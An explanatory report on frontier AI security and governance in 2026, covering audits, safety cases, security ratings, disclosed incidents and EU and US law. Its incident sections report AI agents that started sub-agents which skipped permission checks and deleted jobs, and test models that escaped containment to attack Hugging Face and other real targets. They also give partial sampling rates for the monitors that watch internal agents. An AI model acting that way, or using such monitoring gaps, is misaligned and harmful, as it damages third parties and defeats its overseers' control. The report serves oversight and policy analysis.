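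Bounty contestants had months to attack these filters, and software then did better in two days. Surviving a bounty is therefore less reassuring, because a filter that stops every human entry might still fail against an attacker with similar software.

A check that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Anthropic used to review a sample of its training data and rewards against Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. The review found nothing that existing processes had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a recent repeat found nothing either. The existing processes may be very good, or the review may miss the same problems they do. Reviewers could learn more by planting known faults in the sample and counting how many each process catches.

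### How far an auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Work and access | Estimated cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months on one system, mostly through its API | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
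| AAL-2 | Months, with internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access to models and decisions | Several million dollars a year | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware suppliers |
| AAL-4 | Continuous work by several teams, with surprise inspections and hardware checks | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade the checks |

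In January 2026, only AAL-1 was ready to use. Brundage and colleagues recommended it as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

Letting outsiders see enough of the company is probably a harder problem for a large developer than paying for an audit. A $1 million audit would equal about 0.01% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026.

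An audit can be accurate about everything the auditors examined and still give the wrong impression of the company. Suppose they test a public API and find good login controls, query limits and misuse monitoring. If the model's weights are kept in poorly protected storage, a thief could still steal them. The auditors might also approve the company's best-known product while a more dangerous internal model has weaker controls. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

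Some of the paper's 40-odd co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and could benefit from more demand for audits. Several work at METR, whose review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk the paper counts among the first AAL-1 audits. The paper describes in detail what each level would miss, which makes its proposal more useful than a simple call for more auditing.

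### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

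OpenAI's guidelines cover training runs, but a company could make the same kind of argument about theft. A security case might claim that a criminal syndicate could not copy a particular model within a year, because:

- the inventory lists every copy of the weights
- nobody can copy a listed file alone
- limits on outgoing data cover the whole fleet of servers
- staff can stop a transfer before much of the model has left

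The company would attach evidence to each statement, such as storage scans for the first and a timed exercise for the last. The forgotten copy would disprove the first statement. It would also make the second a weaker reason for confidence, because the two-person rule covers only listed files and any of 400 people could copy this one without a second person. Setting out the argument this way lets a reviewer see how much of it depends on the inventory.

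People who want a project to go ahead may choose evidence that supports it. OpenAI's guidelines, as 卜 describes them, therefore require another employee to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, can each veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately start its procedure for pausing all affected runs. These reviewers still work for OpenAI, so the guidelines also call for giving auditors enough access to check the case.

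### Independence, access and secrecy

A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can favour one likely to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want payment to be independent of the findings, but they recognise that an auditor may still soften a report to win future work. They also want to bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company and to require a waiting period before people move between auditing firms and the companies they audit.

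Other industries often consider an auditor's independence at risk when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm with equally large clients would need at least seven to stay below 15%. There are few frontier developers, so a firm that audits only them might struggle to meet that limit. Brundage and colleagues called for progress by the end of 2026 towards payment models that don't make auditors financially dependent on the companies they audit.

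Access has already caused disputes. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before outside assessors published them. A delay can protect users because publishing a flaw also helps attackers, but without a deadline a company could put off publication indefinitely.

In November, OpenAI announced a pilot to place outside evaluators inside the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research was to send six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models secretly work against their developers. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quoted Apollo's head of research,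 Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

Government testers can also lack access to models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from either company. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would fund them and how to protect their independence.

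Developers have good reason to be careful about outside testers, because each one is another possible way into their systems. Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reportedly involved the same testing vendor (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*). Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors monitored laptops, having them work on company premises, or dividing the audit so that no single team sees everything.

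The auditors also need to keep their tests secret, since a company that can watch the tests can prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried software that runs tests on protected NVIDIA chips and keeps each side's secrets from the other, but only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

A full account of a company's weaknesses would also help attackers. Anthropic gives its full-time employees, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust an unredacted version of its safety roadmap, and gives the public a redacted one. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar division for audits, with full reports for the board and a public summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The scope matters even for a simple rating, such as those in recent reviews that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three of five, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems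 Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*.

### When the evidence expires

The Cloud Security Alliance calls for independent audits at least once a year, and more often after major changes. A company that changes its systems every week could break a control between annual audits. If each change has a 1% chance of breaking a control that the auditors approved, the chance that at least one control breaks within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵², or about 41%.

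Brundage and colleagues recommend more frequent checks for things that change more quickly. Auditors could review governance and general security once or twice a year. A new training run, a product release or a serious incident would lead to an extra review. Software would continuously monitor settings and the behaviour of the public API. In the example of the forgotten copy, a daily scan could have found the file on its first day instead of its 77th.

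Automated red teaming could also make it practical to repeat some tests after every update. Anthropic's system could attack a changed filter within two days, whereas a new bounty might still be running when the next version came out. By January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. Someone will still have to test that AI, for instance by planting suspicious records and checking whether it flags them.

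Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to specify the model version, safety settings and deployment method it covers, and to become invalid when any of these changes materially. There is no agreement yet on which changes are material. If the threshold is too low, a developer that updates its systems every week will always be under review, but if it is too high, customers may rely on a certificate for a system that has since changed substantially.

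## How well protected are the leading AI companies today?

On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviewers had rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. The newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify its report (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, though it may draw on some of the same evidence.

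Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because an outsider can read a company's published policies and talk to people who have worked there, but can't count the accounts that can copy the weights, or try to steal a dummy file to test the defenses. The assessments could be too harsh or too generous, since an outsider may miss secret controls as well as flaws that only the company's staff can see.

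The scale also adds uncertainty. RAND treats the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole, so "just below SL3" could describe a company that lacks one important measure or several. Better access might move either company across the SL3 line, but it would be unlikely to move Anthropic up to SL4, because Anthropic says it isn't protected against the strongest state attackers.

### What Anthropic concedes

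Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering events up to mid-July. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarises its appendix on model weights. Anthropic protects the weights to its own ASL-3 standard, which covers attacks by cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not by sophisticated insiders or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand attacks by those last two groups.

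SL3 is meant to cover insiders, so excluding them may help explain a rating just below that level. Anthropic excludes only "sophisticated" insiders, so both standards may cover an angry employee who copies a file on impulse, though they probably differ on a skilled engineer who plans a theft for months.

The appendix lists ten controls:

- limits on outgoing bandwidth
- approval by two people for access to weights
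- a list of programs allowed to run
- hardware security keys
- authorisation of each device
- restrictions on where cloud storage may be located
- a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts
- separation of networks
- central monitoring for unusual behaviour
- rejection of privileged operations from unapproved locations

Most of these controls are strong versions of ordinary security measures. The list doesn't include confidential computing or fully isolated storage, both of which RAND expects at SL4. Anthropic also attached caveats to six of the ten controls, but redacted the caveats and didn't identify the six. Readers therefore can't tell whether the limitations are minor exceptions or large gaps.

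Anthropic expects model weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing capacity from suppliers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences. As Anthropic makes its models harder to distil and false accounts harder to open, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants the model without its safeguards.

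The weights at risk include those of an unreleased Anthropic model. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an internal system somewhat more capable than its best released model at the time, and objects that ASL-3 is too weak for it. Anthropic's policy recommends stronger security for the industry than the company itself has achieved. According to thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the policy names SL4 and calls for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

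In May, Anthropic doubted that the isolated networks needed for higher levels would be feasible within one or two years. By October, after working on prototypes, it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It still says that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In November, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies have also recruited from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies.

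### How much the monitors see

Anthropic uses models to look for internal AI agents that deceive users, weaken security or sabotage their work. The coverage in the August report was uneven.

| Internal traffic | Share examined |
|---|---|
| Answers with extended reasoning from the most common agent software | All, but without the prompts |
| Other answers with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5%, also without the prompts |
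| Potentially high-impact actions by the most common coding agents | 25%, with the prompts |
| Other API traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2%, with the prompts |
| Everything else | 0.02%, not consistently |

If an agent needed 100 harmful actions and the system sampled each independently at a rate of 0.2%, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18%. The monitor would then have to recognise the action as harmful. A second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but thezvi points out that in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. People review about 50 cases a week.

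A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking this system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic was already operating the system with known weaknesses more severe than any the tester found. In late August, Anthropic said it had extended the monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models.

The August report describes an incident outside the monitored area. An employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff noticed because the jobs disappeared. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. The company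 has added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

An agent that copied a file instead of deleting jobs would have left much less for anyone to notice.

### Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

The *Financial Times* report covers only two companies, and there is much less public evidence about the others. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), no rival has published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of its own failures. Even what is publicly known about OpenAI comes mostly from outside ratings and the company's disclosures after incidents.

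An older assessment, reported in June 2024, did include Google (The Washington Times, 2024). Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US agencies, met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies, and found security at some leading laboratories far too weak to stop spies. Most of the controls described in 2026 did not exist then, so the assessment is a poor guide to Google's protection now.

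In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight companies on safety. The Independent reported that Anthropic came first, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that the Chinese companies had the lowest overall grades. The grades cover how companies manage AI risks in general, so they are not a reliable measure of security. A company could score well for its safety research and still store its weights badly.

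Chinese developers that publish their weights still have to protect unreleased models and techniques. So does Meta, whose language model leaked in 2023. This evidence is not enough to assign an SL rating to Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company.

### A key in a contractor's hands

In April 2026, someone outside Anthropic told the company that its models were being misused. Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which supply human judgements for training, had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

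The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, so nearly all the exposure happened before the company knew. The contractors didn't take model weights, reach customer data or enter Anthropic's core networks.

The contractors could still have collected the model's answers. Anthropic's working definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 transcripts and a measurable improvement in the model trained on them. A program that sent one request every two minutes would collect 10,000 in two weeks. No published evidence suggests that they did this, but thezvi considers distillation the most worrying possible use of the key.

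Press reports from April describe a similar event. According to VKTR, Bloomberg reported that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release. The group guessed where the model was and used access held by an employee of an Anthropic contractor. Jungco reported in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the incident extended beyond the contractor's system. The model and month match the August account, but the method sounds different, so the reports may describe the same incident or a separate one.

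An earlier breach may have helped the group guess the URL pattern. devtake's *A Discord group guessed Anthropic's URL pattern and walked into Claude Mythos* summarises a Fortune report that links the guess to an attack on Mercor, a start-up that supplied AI companies with training data. The attackers reached Mercor through LiteLLM, an open-source software package. breached.company's *Mythos Inside* reports that an extortion group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken about 4 terabytes of data, including source code, identity documents, passwords and cloud keys.

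These are second-hand accounts, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they hold. If the link is real, a weakness in a free software package exposed a supplier, and information from that supplier helped outsiders find an unreleased model. Strong controls on Anthropic's own network would not have stopped any of these steps, but a shorter-lived key or a check on the device making each request might have.

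The month before, Anthropic had itself accidentally exposed Claude Code's source code and left details of Mythos in a data store that anyone could open, according to the law firm Nelson Mullins (2026).

### Filters that were off for eleven months

The longest-running failure in the August report was in application controls. Anthropic runs filters that block requests for help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms through which outside workers rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to its vendors, and it now thinks that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

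The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the filters would have flagged, so staff who checked the usual logs would have seen no alarms.

Anthropic later had a model search every message that people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk:

- 757 came from Anthropic's own teams
- 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards
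- 62 had neither explanation

Staff read all 62, along with 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap on a large scale, because Anthropic had kept the conversations and could search them afterwards. It is weaker evidence that no careful user exploited it through messages that each looked harmless.

Anthropic's February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk. After the discovery, the company raised that report's estimate of the biological and chemical risk from very low to low. It also said that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

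### When the intruder was the company's own model

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had carried out the attack (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). OpenAI had failed to contain the models, and in August it said that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026).

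Anthropic began searching its own test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem. A week later it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents, and the timing of the search supports that criticism.

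Several controls might have prevented or shortened these incidents. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards so that testers could measure what the models could do. It mostly reviewed only a sample of test records, and only after the tests. Protection therefore depended largely on the configuration of the test environment, as Anthropic later identified. Anthropic's reliance on that single layer matters more than the outside evaluator's error in setting it up, because one mistake should not be enough to cause an incident.

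Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to the incidents, which happened in someone else's environment. That is true of its own networks, but the company had supplied a model with reduced safeguards and hadn't made sure the environment was sealed. When it checked its internal tests, it found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox, but it found several configuration errors that models had used. None of these led to a compromise of outside systems.

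A test by the UK's AI Security Institute went wrong in late July without any barrier failing. The institute had deliberately given models internet access and relied on them to stay within the limits of the exercise. Over four days it ran one challenge 122 times, and in ten of those runs the models acted against real targets on the internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and an OpenAI model took the other two. The most serious was an attempt to add malicious code to an open-source project.

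Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused higher-risk training environments. The incidents came after months of security work. In an effort that began in April, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams had stopped developing most new features. But that work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations.

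In a later assessment, Anthropic said that its tests of the models' behaviour before release also "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has added tests that target the behaviour directly, including a task with a configuration error and no permitted solution. These should catch a repeat of the same failure more reliably than a new kind of failure.

### What the known incidents leave out

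The companies often learned of these failures through luck or from other people. An outsider reported the misused key. Deleted jobs revealed the unmonitored agents. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, and OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. Someone who quietly copied a model's weights might produce none of these signals. Invited attackers can't reveal what a spy has already taken, but they can find some weaknesses first. In September, for example, Rao (2026) reported in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* that participants in a bug-hunting programme had used Claude to break into ChatGPT.

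Most of the disclosed failures happened in contractors' accounts, external test environments and lightly monitored internal tools. None is known to have exposed model weights. The central stores of weights may be much better protected than these outlying systems. Failures in the outlying systems may also be easier to see, because more outsiders work there and can report them.

The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare companies' security. Anthropic appears in most of these cases partly because it published a detailed report about itself, so a company that discloses less can look safer. Even Anthropic's report is incomplete. The company had Claude review a draft, and Claude objected that one especially informative incident had been removed entirely. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

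The review by Bengio and colleagues reports no publicly documented theft of weights, but this also needs careful interpretation, because its value as evidence depends on how likely a theft is to become public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before looking at the public record someone thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If a theft would become public only 20% of the time, the lack of any report lowers that estimate to (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. If a theft would become public 90% of the time, the estimate falls to about 4%. The second figure would be reassuring, but one company took three months to notice its own models attacking real systems, so there is little reason to assume that a state's theft would become public so reliably.

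## Which laws and standards demand more than ordinary IT security?

A company with a respected security certificate could still have had any of the failures that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. General security standards help an organisation manage its own risks and mostly let it decide how strong an attacker it needs to stop. Newer standards also cover attacks specific to AI. The European Union, California and New York have gone further by passing laws on frontier models, but these laws rely heavily on what developers promise in their own documents.

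### Standards that any company can use

To earn an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, an organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to reduce them and shows an outside auditor that it manages the process properly. An organisation that rates theft by a foreign state as unlikely can accept that risk, record the decision and still pass.

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion of a service company's controls. A Type II report covers a period of months, so it is better evidence than a check on a single day. But the company designs the controls that the accountants test.

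US federal agencies must use NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of controls that the draft SL5 standard extends. An agency picks a low, moderate or high set of controls according to how much harm a failure would do, including harm to the public. This approach is closer to what supporters of stricter AI security want, though the choice still depends on the potential harm rather than on who might attack.

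NIST has begun to adapt its general guidance to AI. In August 2025 it proposed overlays on SP 800-53 for several uses of AI, including agents and model development. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI.

The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, with 13 principles covering a system's life cycle from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European Standard, EN 304 223. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June, explain how model developers can apply the alliance's 18-domain AI controls matrix.

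| Standard | Who it covers | Layers | Names an attacker to resist? | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Any organisation | Logical and physical | No | Only if a contract or law requires it | Certification bodies |
| SOC 2 | Companies that handle customers' data | Mostly logical and physical | No | Only by contract | Accounting firms |
| NIST SP 800-53 | US federal systems; others by choice | Logical and physical, some application | No | Yes, for federal agencies | Assessors working for the agency |
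| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft, December 2025) | Any organisation that uses AI or faces attackers who do | Mostly logical and application | No | No | The organisation itself |
| NIST overlays for AI (proposed August 2025) | Developers and users of AI | Mostly logical and application | No | No | The organisation itself |
| UK code of practice | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Mostly logical and application | No | No | No official body |
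| ETSI EN 304 223 | Much the same as the UK code | Mostly logical and application | No | No | Whoever the company or its customers choose |
| Cloud Security Alliance matrix, v1.1 | Model, application and service providers | All three | No | No | Independent assessors, at least once a year |

The AI-specific standards name attacks, such as poisoned data and prompt injection, but not attackers, so they leave open how much security is enough. Either a modest system that stops a careless employee or a very expensive one that might stop a state could satisfy an instruction to encrypt model weights and restrict access to them.

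Most of these newer standards contain little about buildings and guards because they are written for companies that already have a general security programme. The Cloud Security Alliance tells developers to align their audits with ISO 27001 and with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages AI as a whole. None of the available certificates requires a developer to determine whether ten professional thieves could steal its best model.

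### What "adequate" means in Europe

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the duty covers the data centre as well as the network.

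The Act doesn't define "adequate", but one of its recitals, which guide interpretation without creating duties, gives some help. The recital, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft among the dangers to consider, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and datasets with cyber and physical access controls. The protection should last, "if appropriate", for the model's whole lifecycle.

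The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives more detail. Signing is optional, and providers can demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the code also covers insider risks.

A signatory's security measures depend on its "Security Goal" (ALLAI, 2025). The signatory must state in this goal which attackers it intends to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. No standard in the table requires this. But the signatory writes the goal itself, so if it leaves out foreign intelligence services, the Commission would have to argue that the signatory should have expected them.

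The code's security commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. As open-weight models improve, more closed models will qualify for this exception.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, restrict a model's availability and impose penalties, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales. The office has also launched a secure whistleblower channel, announced in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). It could matter a lot for security, because employees often know about weaknesses that outsiders can't see.

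The office has few people for this work. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the responsible unit had 36 staff, and Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for a security team of about 100 at a single developer. The Commission will therefore have to rely mainly on documents and outside experts.

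### Does the law reach a model that escapes from a test?

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their networks and buildings. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the main aim was to learn how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). If a company ignores such a request, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering.

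Virkkunen didn't name the companies. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and linked the requests to the summer's break-ins at outside organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. It wanted to know, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't escape, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). These may be the same requests as in August, since Virkkunen described the same topics both times.

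Formal proceedings could open in December or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the two companies' replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

Any case would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argues that the exemption covers both incidents. He calls it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report.

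An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market. Hugging Face has customers in the EU, and the Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison explains why a regulator would want to act, but it doesn't settle what the law covers. The official's reading relies on the model's effects on others, whereas the exemption depends on what the company was doing with the model.

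The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The Commission could cite this exclusion, but it fits an accidental escape poorly, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, with rules on approval and consent.

Apollo Research argues that the Act can also apply once a company deploys a model internally, even if customers never see it. On this reading, investigators would ask whether staff were already using the model for ordinary work when the incident happened. If they were, the company would find it harder to describe the model as purely experimental.

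A developer's most capable model is usually one it hasn't released, and a thief can copy the weights as soon as a useful checkpoint exists. If the exemption covers everything before release, the duty to protect a model could begin months after the model becomes worth stealing. That would be hard to reconcile with the recital's reference to the entire lifecycle, though the recital can't override the exemption.

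### Promises that a state can enforce

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, avoids part of this problem by covering models that a company uses only internally. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for those practices.

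According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. This gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework's promises vague. A company that promises two-person approval for every copy of the weights breaks that promise the first time an engineer copies them alone, but if it promises only "appropriate access controls", a prosecutor would have to show that the controls were inappropriate.

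SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign government secretly copied a model and used it for research, the developer would probably not have to report the theft on that ground.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

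We can test the effect of these penalties by assuming that every theft in the earlier example also led to the maximum fine. In that example, a $200 million control cuts the chance of theft by five percentage points, for an expected gain to the firm of $50 million.

- California's $1 million fine adds 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 to the expected gain.
- Anthropic's revenue was about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. If the full year brings in twice that, a 3% fine in the EU would be about $980 million, which adds $49 million.

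Even with the EU fine, the firm would gain only about $99 million and wouldn't buy the control. The firm would break even only if the fine were $3 billion, or about 9% of sales. Real fines would be less certain, because regulators punish firms for breaking the rules, and a theft can happen even when a firm has followed them. The Commission's power to restrict a model in the EU may therefore be a stronger threat than its power to fine.

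### Washington in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that sets security requirements for frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

The proposals would affect security in different ways:

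- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A check at that point could come too late for weights that have existed for months, or for a model that the company never releases.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a spy who copies weights is not a model acting by itself.

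Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so they would not apply before mid-2028 even if Congress passed the bill immediately.

Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that Trump administration officials were working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised the approach as "ad-hoc". By October the administration had a framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a de facto licensing system. The administration hadn't published it, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it barred companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

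A company can be justified in keeping the details of a defence secret, but if it doesn't publish its rules, customers and researchers can't check whether it follows them.

Regulators can also use existing consumer law. On October 14, the Federal Trade Commission demanded that OpenAI and Anthropic hand over documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

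OpenAI proposed federal rules in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) credited the proposal as one of the first comprehensive frameworks from a frontier developer, but found it much more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure risk, where to set thresholds or who should assess companies. Congress could override state laws quickly and remove the duties they impose long before the federal replacements worked.

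### If the model can do this, protect it like that

European and Californian rules both rely on companies' own frameworks, so their effect depends heavily on how those frameworks are written. A good framework pairs a level of danger with a level of protection. For instance, if a model can break into well-defended systems without human help, its weights must be safe from ten professionals with a $1 million budget. If the company can't provide that protection, it stops development or release until it can.

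Google DeepMind's 2025 framework came close to this form. It recommended one of RAND's security levels for each dangerous capability, and its highest recommendation was for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard likewise specifies which attackers it covers and which it doesn't.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company designed to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code, is less specific about security. It sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers. In the top tier for hacking, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help.

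The security section lists encryption, approval by several people, limits on access to model parameters, staff screening and restricted outgoing traffic. It also cites ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. But it doesn't specify whether top-tier models get stronger protection than bottom-tier ones, or which attackers the measures should stop. OpenAI keeps a separate Preparedness Framework, which it says sometimes goes beyond what the law requires.

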